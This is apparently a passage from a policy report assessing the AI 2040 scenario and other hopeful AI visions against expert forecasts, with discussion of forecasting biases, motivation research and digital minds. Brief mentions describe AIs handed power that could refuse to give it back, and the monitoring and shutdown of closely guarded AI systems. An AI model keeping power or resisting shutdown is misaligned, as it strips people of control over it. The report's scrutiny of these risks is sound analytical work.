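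Friedman would begin with crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres, joint tests for specific dangers and concessions that either side can withdraw. Kokotajlo has moved partway towards this approach. By late July 2026, he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese developers largely build on American progress, he expects a slower United States to slow China too. His plan requires less trust at the start, but the United States would have to act before it knew whether China would follow.

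### What the writers want and what they merely expect

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo to criticise its drafts as a part-time consultant for about a year. It then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the scenario, which he did in *Selective Optimism*. He calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast, and his main criticism is that readers can't tell which events the writers want, which they merely accept, and which they include for realism.

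Ngo's best example is the handover. In the story, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and give them power in 2040, which Ngo considers far too abrupt for ordinary citizens to understand and consent to. AI 2040 might treat 2040 as the ideal date, or as the latest date before the agreement falls apart. These are very different recommendations, but the story would be the same for both.

His other example is the speed of progress after the slowdown. AI 2040 describes centuries of science happening in a few years, and Ngo doubts that anyone wants this, even people who campaign for faster AI. Presenting it as the hopeful outcome may make slower futures look unrealistic, which would make them harder to achieve.

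According to Mowshowitz, the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and Larsen has pointed critics to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. This answers the question for anyone who reads the supplement, but most people will know little more than the title, which contains a date the authors would like to postpone. Ngo advised them to remove every date after the agreement. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates. He has a point, since without the dates nobody could have worked out when the monitoring equipment has to be ready.

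Ngo also objects to the idea of a race with China. He expects AI to cause so much trouble inside both countries that their leaders become cautious on their own, and he worries that constant talk of a race will help start one. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think in these terms, so a plan that ignored them would not persuade anyone there. Kokotajlo's newer preference for domestic regulation is closer to Ngo's view.

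The last disagreement is about speed. AI's test results have improved much faster than its effects on the world, and Ngo thinks *AI 2040* needs to explain why this gap would suddenly close. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI is already speeding up AI research, which he considers its most important effect. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but much weaker evidence that the economy could almost double in a year. Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the plan but wants people to consider it seriously, also finds the economic projections too optimistic. He thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were slower. That seems right for the inspections and the ceiling, but less so for the dividend, which growth has to pay for.

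### Readers who find the result bleak

Some readers would not want this future even if the plan worked. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, expects the plan to miss its goals and also destroy things the critic cares about. Others object to the controls on computing power, which they see as a step towards authoritarian government. Citizens would also have little bargaining power if the AIs or their governments turned out to be less kind than expected, because 92 percent of people would have no paid work and AI would have the final say over weapons.

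Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to reach wrong answers, and hopes the warning signs would persuade governments to switch to Plan S.

How bleak the plan looks depends largely on what readers compare it with. Alexander compares it with human extinction or rule by a small elite, which he expects if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Next to those, losing a job but receiving a large dividend is an excellent outcome. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology compares the plan with normal life, so sees only the inspections, the lost jobs and the transfer of power. Mowshowitz agrees that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were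 not coming before 2050.

Buterin says he doesn't know which of these worlds we live in. He proposes that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. People who expect no such crisis could accept this because they think they would give up nothing by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, since developers have already passed several of what people once considered obvious warning signs. Some of the signs might also come too late, since in *AI 2040* the two governments sign in 2029, several years before most Americans lose their jobs.

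## Checking hopeful claims against expert forecasts

Disagreements about *AI 2040* are mostly about how much AI will change the world, and how soon. Forecasting panels have made numerical forecasts for many of those changes. Anyone writing a hopeful report can use these forecasts to see which parts of their story experts already expect and which need more argument.

### Turning a story into claims

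"AI ends the diseases of poverty" is too vague to check. Forecasters need to know what to measure, where, by what date and under which conditions. They could work with "If AI progress is rapid, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill fewer than 100,000 people worldwide in 2050". The next step is to find a panel that has answered this question, or one close to it, and compare the scenario's figure with the panel's median and range.

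A range can show how far apart the experts' answers are or how unsure each expert is. For example, everyone on a panel might expect growth of about 5 percent and give a one-in-ten chance that it will exceed 10 percent. These experts agree, but each is very unsure.

A claim close to the median expert forecast needs little defence. Scenarios don't have to be likely, so a claim that the typical expert gives a one-in-ten chance can still be useful, but the writers should explain what would have to happen that most experts don't expect. If a claim lies far outside the range of forecasts, moving it to a later date may be enough to make it credible.

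Most hopeful outcomes also depend on policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast changes under different decisions, because officials can't tell from a probability alone whether their actions would change it. For a scenario with a robot tax, a panel could forecast poverty with and without the tax.

### Fewer deaths and longer lives

The forecasts that most closely match the claims in positive-future reports come from the tenth wave of LEAP, the monthly expert panel. This wave covered AI's possible benefits and ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) gives the results.

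For most questions, the forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute explains these conditions in its report on the previous wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow (a 34 percent fall) and 500,000 if it is rapid (an 80 percent fall). Superforecasters and members of the public also expect deaths to fall further if progress is rapid, but they predict a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

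Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would greatly reduce deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in the near term, because people keep dying of these diseases for lack of money and working health systems. Their argument is convincing, since doctors can already control HIV and cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria. Others thought AI could reduce the deaths indirectly by making the worst-affected regions less poor. A scenario in which the three diseases disappear by 2050 is therefore more hopeful than the panel's forecasts, and its writers should explain who would pay for the clinics.

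The median forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 are 85 years with slow AI and 95 with rapid AI, compared with 79 in 2023. Life expectancy here means how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates never changed.

The ten-year gap looks smaller next to the historical trend. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. If it rose at the same rate for another 77 years, it would be 92 in 2100. The forecast for rapid AI is only three years above that, and the forecast for slow AI is seven years below it. The experts apparently expect gains to become harder without powerful AI, which is plausible, partly because deaths in childhood are already rare.

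Many forecasters expected richer Americans to gain more years than poorer ones. The optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways most people could afford. Some also pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live much longer than in the United States, so part of the gain would only require the United States to catch up.

### Richer, but hardly more satisfied

Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow by 5 percent in 2050. Developing and emerging economies averaged nearly 6 percent growth in the 2000s and grew by 4.4 percent in 2025. The median expert expects them to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid.

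Poor countries have become richer as workers moved into more productive jobs. Some forecasters argued that AI would end this process. Robots could also bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

These forecasts cast doubt on a vision like the World Economic Forum's "shared economic prosperity". If a rich country's economy is ten times the size of a poor one's, and they grow at the recent rates of 2 and 4.4 percent a year respectively, the rich economy would be 5.6 times as large as the poor one after 25 years. At the rapid-AI rates of 5 and 6 percent, it would be 7.9 times as large. In the rapid-AI case, both countries would be much richer, but the poor one would catch up more slowly than it does now.

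The panel also estimated what AI is worth to American adults who use chatbots, measured by the payment they would want to give it up for a month. The panel's median estimate is about $450 in 2026, or $5,400 a year, and $1,500 a month in 2030 if progress is rapid. In experiments from 2019, people wanted $17,530 a year to give up search engines and $3,648 to give up online maps, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. The panel's averages depend heavily on a minority of keen users, and some forecasters expected them to fall as more casual users join.

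The forecasters don't expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. The Gallup World Poll asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advances, and none is above 6.1. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid and the recent inflation hardly changed the score. Those who expected no improvement also thought that few people would share in the wealth, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

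A flat score wouldn't prove that life had stayed the same, because the top of Gallup's scale is the best life a person can imagine, and people may imagine a better one as conditions improve. Still, a report that predicts a happier population in 2040 can't cite this panel in support. It would need separate evidence, for instance on friendship or free time.

### Amodei's compressed century

Some hopeful claims go much further. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes what could happen in the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The essay is one person's view, and his company sells AI. Amodei calls his figures guesses and would like a group of specialists to write a better version, so it is fair to compare his figures with those of an expert panel.

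His central claim is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that it is often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than long experiments. Many of these discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

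If a lack of talent is holding these discoveries back, millions of brilliant AI systems could make them at least ten times as fast. Amodei doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

| Subject | Amodei's claim for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | Closest panel median with rapid AI |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | 500,000 deaths from three major diseases in 2050 |
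| Life expectancy | Doubles to about 150 years | 95 years in the United States in 2100 |
| Growth in developing countries | 20 percent a year, as a "dream scenario" | Close to 6 percent in 2050 |

Amodei's claim about infectious disease is closer to the panel's forecast than it first appears. He separates inventing a treatment from delivering it, and guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, so this could mean about half as many deaths from the three diseases by the mid-2030s. The panel forecasts 500,000 deaths in 2050, down from 2.5 million in 2023. If deaths fell by the same percentage every year, they would also halve by about 2035.

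The gap between hopeful claims and expert forecasts is very large for life expectancy. Amodei argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another century's worth of progress could double it again. He admits that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and that slowing ageing is a different problem. He also notes that it may not be possible to tell within ten years whether efforts to slow ageing have worked. Scenario writers who want a claim people can check sooner could use the death rate of 80-year-olds.

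Some claims can be checked with arithmetic instead of an expert panel. Amodei thinks AI could reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, and notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, a 95 percent fall would take 148 years, and compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into a decade would cut deaths by 64 to 87 percent. Reaching 95 percent would also take discoveries that reduce deaths more than past ones did. Amodei suggests some, such as drugs that stop cancers before they grow.

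The growth claim also needs correcting. Amodei writes that 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level, roughly $13,000, in five to ten years. At that rate, the region would reach only about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Population growth of about 2.5 percent a year would reduce the ten-year figure to less than $10,000. Amodei is much less confident about growth than about medicine, because economies depend more on people and institutions. He says the dream scenario won't happen by default.

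### From 5 percent to a doubling every year

*AI 2040* is even more radical. The AI Futures Project regards its description of the plan's effects as a prediction, so forecasters can dispute the economic figures. The table shows how much an economy would grow in ten years at different growth rates.

| Source | Growth per year | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend in advanced economies | 2% | 1.2 times |
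| Karger and colleagues, median economist, United States with rapid AI | 3.5% | 1.4 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, advanced economies in 2050 with rapid AI | 5% | 1.6 times |
| The same expert's one-in-ten chance | 10% or more | At least 2.6 times |
| *AI 2040*, average for the world in the 2030s | About 70% | About 200 times |
| *AI 2040*, the most that governments allow | 100% | 1,024 times |

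The economists in the study by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year in general and 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress. By 2050, the extra percentage point would make the economy 25 percent larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. *AI 2040* describes an economy that would grow by more than 25 percent in half a year.

The panel and the AI Futures Project disagree much less about the technology than they appear to in the table. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI equals the best people at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030, which is earlier than the pause at expert level in *AI 2040*. Their main disagreement is about what such AI would do to the economy.

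In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable and call that "already massive". They expect AI to affect growth only after long and unpredictable delays. Moll and Imas also note that Amodei has more recently spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, while the economic model from his company, Anthropic, reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* puts GDP 32 percent higher by 2030 in that scenario.

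AI may speed up only part of the economy, which is one reason for caution. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes an estimate by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If AI makes office and other intellectual workers 30 percent more productive, and their work makes up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, that is only about 1.7 percent a year.

The limit remains even if AI is perfect. If AI did the intellectual 60 percent instantly and for free, and everyone moved to the remaining 40 percent, the economy could become at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as large. Spread over a decade, that would be an excellent growth rate of almost 10 percent a year, but the gain could happen only once.

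*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) considers an economy in which robots or AIs that cost nothing replace every worker. Growth then depends only on physical limits, such as how quickly factories can produce more factories, and could be very fast. Even if robots can do any job in 2030, somebody still has to build billions of them. Writers who want a scenario with growth of 70 percent a year therefore have to show how mines, power stations and factories multiply, as well as how clever the AI becomes.

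Few people seem comfortable with growth forecasts between those of economists and those of AI people. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *AI in 2040*, a speaker predicts that economists will call the group insane for suggesting 10 percent growth by 2035, and that AI people will call it insane for suggesting only 10 percent.

### Why details convince people

*AI 2040* describes the treaty that governments sign, how inspectors find the chips and where the data centres are. These details make the story easier to believe, but they also make the complete story less likely, because each one the outcome depends on might not happen.

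In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

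The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made the same mistake, by a smaller margin, about oil. They gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 percent chance.

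Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. For example, a break in relations seems quite likely after an invasion, and this impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both events will happen.

Part of the difference may be because the longer version gave its readers a useful idea, and the first group had not thought of Poland. But that can't explain results from people who answered both questions. When 147 students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group.

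The share of students who made this mistake fell to 25 percent when they had to estimate how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and to 11 percent when they also had to estimate how many were over 55. Scenario makers can copy this by asking a panel, "Out of 100 possible futures, in how many do the countries sign a treaty? In how many of those does it last until 2040?"

This helps the panel more than the readers, who never see the shorter version next to the long scenario. *Burdensome Details*, an essay about the same experiments, warns that people who correct themselves in a direct comparison haven't solved the general problem.

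Tversky and Kahneman consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge probability. One reason is that a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a better story than a plan that fails in one of many unlikely ways. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for separately estimating the chance that its agreement collapses.

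### What ten conditions do to the odds

If a good outcome needs ten independent conditions, and each has an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance that all ten are met is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The table shows other combinations.

| Chance of each condition | 3 conditions | 5 conditions | 10 conditions | 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
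| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

This calculation should include only the conditions that the outcome needs. For example, the Chinese data centres in *AI 2040* could be in Norway instead of Canada without changing the ending. Scenario writers would help readers by listing the necessary conditions separately from the details that only make the story vivid.

The conditions in a real scenario are rarely independent. For example, a government that has signed an inspection treaty is more likely to pay for inspectors. The chance that every condition holds is therefore the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first holds, and so on. If a scenario has ten conditions, and the first has an 80 percent chance and each of the others has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50 percent.

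Conditions can also work against each other, which makes it less likely that all of them will hold. Extensive automation could pay for a generous basic income, but it would weaken the unions that might defend that income.

A society might reach a good future by several routes. If there were three independent routes, each with a 10.7 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.893³, or about 29 percent. But if all three need AI that people can trust, the total can't be higher than the chance of getting such AI. A low probability for one detailed story therefore doesn't show that a good future is unlikely. To estimate how likely a good future is, report makers need to ask a panel about the outcome itself, without specifying a route.

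### What "if AI progress is rapid" leaves out

The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI may not isolate the effect of AI, because the two worlds may differ in other ways. Suppose AI has no effect on tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, and that these diseases will kill 1.5 million people in 2050, or two million if there is a war over Taiwan. Such a war would also slow AI down, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. If war occurs in 30 percent of the slow futures and none of the rapid ones, the slow futures would average 1.65 million deaths, 150,000 more than the rapid ones, entirely because of the war. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

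The gap could also be too small, because the conditions describe progress only up to 2030. AI in the slow world might reach the same level in 2040 and then have 60 years to improve people's health by 2100. The forecasts therefore compare powerful AI that arrives early with AI that may just become powerful later.

The overall probability of such fast growth also depends on how likely the rapid scenario is. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave an average probability of 14 percent that a similar scenario would best match the world in 2030. If growth of 10 percent or more in 2050 has a one-in-ten chance in that scenario, the scenario adds only 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability. This calculation combines figures from different groups. The overall probability should be higher than 1.4 percent because powerful AI that arrives after 2030 could also cause fast growth,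 but it is still well below 10 percent.

Such probabilities are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel, and the post *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented a question about AI progress scenarios. The question asked people to predict how others would judge the outcome rather than to give their own probability.

Most of the panel's gloomiest forecasts are also for the rapid world. In the wave on risks, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance in the rapid world, and 2 percent in the slow world, that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With rapid AI, the median expert also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The forecast life expectancy of 95 years depends on the same condition,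 so reports that quote it should include these figures too.

### A record of underestimating AI

Experts have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of 60 percent for AI solving, or helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. This happened about 14 years early. In September 2026, Moll and Imas pointed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. A 60 percent chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6 percent a year, so the median forecast implied less than a 10 percent chance of this happening so soon.

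One surprise is weak evidence, but AI also improved faster than the panel expected on software tasks, and the forecast dates in the large survey of AI researchers had already become much earlier.

All of these errors concern what AI can do, so they are a good reason to take the rapid world more seriously than its 14 percent suggests. They are weaker evidence that growth in that world will be above 5 percent, because experts who are too cautious about the technology can still be right about how long hospitals, factories and governments take to use it.

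Nobody can yet test the second kind of judgement. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose probabilities are reliable. Conditional forecasts make this worse, because the world will follow only one course before 2030, and forecasts that assume a different one can never be scored. Report writers can reduce the problem by also asking for forecasts with nearer dates, such as deaths from malaria in 2029. If the panel is badly wrong about those, readers will have reason to distrust its figures for 2050.

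## Deciding how hopeful a report should be

Even with reliable forecasts, a positive-future report's writers have to choose how much better than the expected future their scenario should be. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the world's average life satisfaction to be about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 in 2040. A scenario that reaches 5.6 gives officials little to aim for because experts already expect it, while one that reaches 9.5 gives them no usable route because no country has ever come close. A score of 7.5 would also be far above the forecast, but Finland has scored higher than that for years, so writers could study what people there have that others lack.

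A report can describe a very good future without relying on very unlikely events. Ending deaths from malaria would be wonderful, and most of the steps are familiar, such as paying for clinics, drugs and bed nets. It would be far more surprising for two rival governments to open their AI laboratories to each other, but that step alone would not make anyone healthier.

### The case for hopeful visions

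In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, argues that preventing an apocalypse is not enough and people also need visions of utopia. If AGI is going to transform society, they have to decide which transformations they want. Cave draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century and proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope".

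Many people distrust utopias mainly because of the twentieth century. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter* describes how industrial warfare and totalitarian social engineering made utopias look naive or sinister, while dystopian novels such as *1984* began to look realistic. Totalitarian rulers were sure they knew what the right society was and gave nobody a way out of it. A scenario writer could therefore show humility by checking that people in the imagined society can leave, vote out the government and repeal its main policies. *AI 2040* would have trouble passing this check, because its AIs could refuse to give their powers back.

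A normative scenario can offer hope without confidence. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, a review of a new book on utopias, McManus (2026) writes that utopians at their best offer "hope without guarantees", which he places between blind optimism and resigned realism.

Another argument for hopeful visions is that few people who know the risks of AI write them. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons for this. Some people in AI safety think extinction is so likely that they work only on avoiding it. Those who work on policy don't want to look weird, and recent progress has drawn researchers towards concrete technical problems. If these people don't describe good futures, readers will mostly hear about such futures from people who worry less about the risks.

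Cave's essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a new institute that belongs to Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers. Its directors are Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a president at Google (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute states that its essays reflect their authors' ideas and that readers should not take them as Google's official view.

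Cave works at a university, and his argument is no weaker because of who published it. The institute's first essays also cover less hopeful subjects, including how to monitor AI for deception and, in an essay co-written by the economist Alex Imas, eleven policies for responding to economic disruption. But Google benefits if people think about the good that AGI could do, and the institute chooses which visions to publish. A reader could test the institute's independence by checking whether it has published a hopeful essay in which Google ends up smaller or nobody builds AGI.

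### Amodei's reasons for restraint

Dario Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* by giving four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. These reasons apply to scenario reports to different degrees.

He wants to put effort where it changes the most, and he thinks people's actions can greatly change the risks, whereas market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway. This is a good reason not to write about profitable cancer drugs, which companies will develop without encouragement, but a weaker reason not to write about malaria clinics for people who can't pay. A hopeful report can therefore be most useful when it concentrates on benefits that markets neglect.

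Amodei also worries that a company praising its own technology will sound like a propagandist. The risk is smaller for a government office with nothing to sell, but much the same for a non-profit that takes money from AI companies.

His third concern is grandiosity. He dislikes it when public figures talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. This is another reason for report makers to ask the people who would have to live in a future whether they want it.

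Finally, he thinks uploaded minds, space travel and other "sci-fi" themes put most readers off and bring in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He is probably right about most readers, but a writer who leaves out everything that sounds strange may also leave out something important, such as the possibility of conscious computers.

Amodei wrote the essay despite these concerns because he thinks people need something to fight for. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he writes. Psychologists have tested a similar claim.

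### What hopeful images do to effort

*The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of hopeful thinking. A positive expectation is a judgement that a desired future is likely, while a positive fantasy is a pleasant daydream about that future, however likely it is. European experts made a similar distinction when they rated AI policies separately for probability and desirability.

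The researchers studied graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students about to take an exam and patients about to have a hip replaced. They measured expectations and fantasies first, and effort and success weeks or months later. In all four groups, people with positive expectations tried harder and did better, but people with positive fantasies did worse. For example, the more positively patients fantasised about their recovery, the worse their physical therapists judged it to be two weeks after the operation.

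These studies don't show whether the fantasies caused the poor results. A badly prepared student may daydream about a good grade because the truth is unpleasant. To test this, Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, had some participants fantasise positively and compared them with control groups. Those who had fantasised coped less well with everyday life. In related experiments, positive fantasies also made people less willing to give money, effort or time to charity.

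Daydreaming about success can reduce effort, probably because it lets people enjoy the success in advance. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) describe such fantasies as showing a wonderful future reached easily and smoothly. They think whether these fantasies reduce effort depends on what the way to the goal is like.

One remedy, which psychologists call mental contrasting, is to think about a wish and then about what stands in its way. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) give the example of a student who dreams of graduate school but doesn't study for the entrance exam. If she compares the dream with her habit of going to parties, she can see what she has to change.

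Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) tested this in four experiments on different areas of life. They measured commitment by people's plans, feelings about the goal and effort.

| What people think about | Commitment if they expect success | Commitment if they expect failure |
|---|---|---|
| The wish and then the present reality | Strong | Weak |
| Only the wish | Moderate | Moderate |
| Only the present reality | Moderate | Moderate |

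Mental contrasting makes people's commitment depend on their chances of success, so it can also lead them to give up. Giving up is useful if the chances really are poor, because people can put their effort into something else. Thinking only about the present reality doesn't help either, so the experiments don't support making reports gloomy.

If readers of scenarios react the same way, a report that describes only a wonderful 2040 will leave them mildly interested whether or not the plan could work. Describing the obstacles too will win strong support for plans that seem likely to work and reduce support for those that don't. This could hurt a plan with low odds of success, such as the one in *AI 2040*, so that report also needs to explain the stakes.

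However, these findings may not carry over to policy reports. Most participants had personal goals and could do a lot to reach them, whereas a health official who reads a scenario for 2040 needs a budget, a minister's support and often a foreign government's cooperation before anything happens. The participants also already wanted the job or the grade, while a report may have to persuade its readers that a future is desirable. The experiments on charity are the closest match, because they concern effort on behalf of other people.

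Scenario makers could test this at little cost. They could randomly assign half of a group of officials to read the hopeful story alone and the other half to read the same story with its obstacles. A month later, they could count how many people in each half had acted on it, such as by asking for a briefing or drafting a proposal. Until somebody runs such a test, the existing experiments are a good reason to include obstacles but not proof that doing so would change policy.

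### Whose good counts

A report also has to make clear whose lives would go well in the future it describes. Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is, so a panel of experts may call a future good when most of the people living in it would not.

The same problem exists between countries. All five main reports come from Europe or the United States. They can still take poorer countries into account, but a common measure of success, the size of the economy, makes it easy to overlook those countries.

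Suppose a rich country and a poor country have equal populations. The table compares two possible futures. Its last column uses the common economic assumption that each doubling of income improves a person's life by about the same amount.

| | Income in the rich country | Income in the poor country | Average income | Doublings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $60,000 | $3,000 | $31,500 | – |
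| Future A | $120,000 | $3,000 | $61,500 | 0.5 |
| Future B | $66,000 | $12,000 | $39,000 | 1.07 |

Future A looks much better by average income, but Future B looks about twice as good by doublings, because the people in the poor country gain two each. A report that describes only the growth of the world economy in effect uses average income as its measure, perhaps without anyone having discussed the choice. A report can avoid this by also giving the income of the poorest fifth of the world's people.

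Some people think computers might one day have good or bad lives too. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about this in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI experts, forecasters and philosophers. A digital mind here means a computer system, such as an AI system or a simulation of a brain, that can have subjective experiences and whose life can go at least roughly as well or badly as a typical person's.

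The median participant gave a 90 percent probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probability that somebody will have created a digital mind was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Most participants thought AGI would come before digital minds.

If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, the median participant expected digital minds to have as much capacity for well-being and suffering as a billion people within another five years, or roughly a ninth of humanity's capacity. Participants disagreed about whether these lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Some thought developers would design the systems to be happy, and others feared neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training.

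The researchers warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Another survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and others, provides a partial check. AI researchers and members of the American public both saw an even chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050, the same date as in the smaller survey. So the date may not depend much on the choice of participants. But agreement between experts and the public is weak evidence because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

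A 40 percent probability is too high for a scenario set in 2040 to ignore without explanation. If the billions of closely guarded AIs in *AI 2040* could suffer, this would be a serious moral problem in an otherwise hopeful future. Caviola and Saad's participants mentioned that monitoring and shutdown protect people but could harm digital minds. They also mentioned ways that protecting people and protecting digital minds could support each other. For instance, people have less need to control AI systems by force if those systems share human goals.

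Including digital minds also carries a danger. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) warns that some people at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. A scenario writer who judged futures only by their total happiness could also conclude that this risk is worth taking, because computers can hold far more minds than the number of people the Earth can feed.

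A report can state its assumption about whether machines can be conscious without settling the question. For example, it could count its future as good only if people survive and govern themselves, and advanced AI systems get regular welfare checks. Participants were divided but leaned slightly in favour of a moratorium on digital minds until 2040. A moratorium would give a scenario's characters time to learn more.

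### Keeping many good futures open

People who can't agree on whose good counts may still agree on what would help them decide. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

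MacAskill presents this approach as an alternative to two others. In one, utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. He objects that people in every generation have been confident about this and wrong, so our own utopias would probably look terrible to our descendants.

The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. The futurist Kevin Kelly (2026) calls the result protopia and, in *Protopia*, defends it as a plausible future of small improvements. He thinks a world without problems would be boring and stop progress, and that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this approach but doubts that it is enough for superintelligence, which would cause many huge problems at once. Solving them one at a time doesn't settle which to put first, such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down so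 that people can become wiser and safer.

MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. Its people would also be able to reflect on their values, and good arguments would win out over time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds more concrete measures, including preventing an autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about who governs space, and giving new global agreements an end date.

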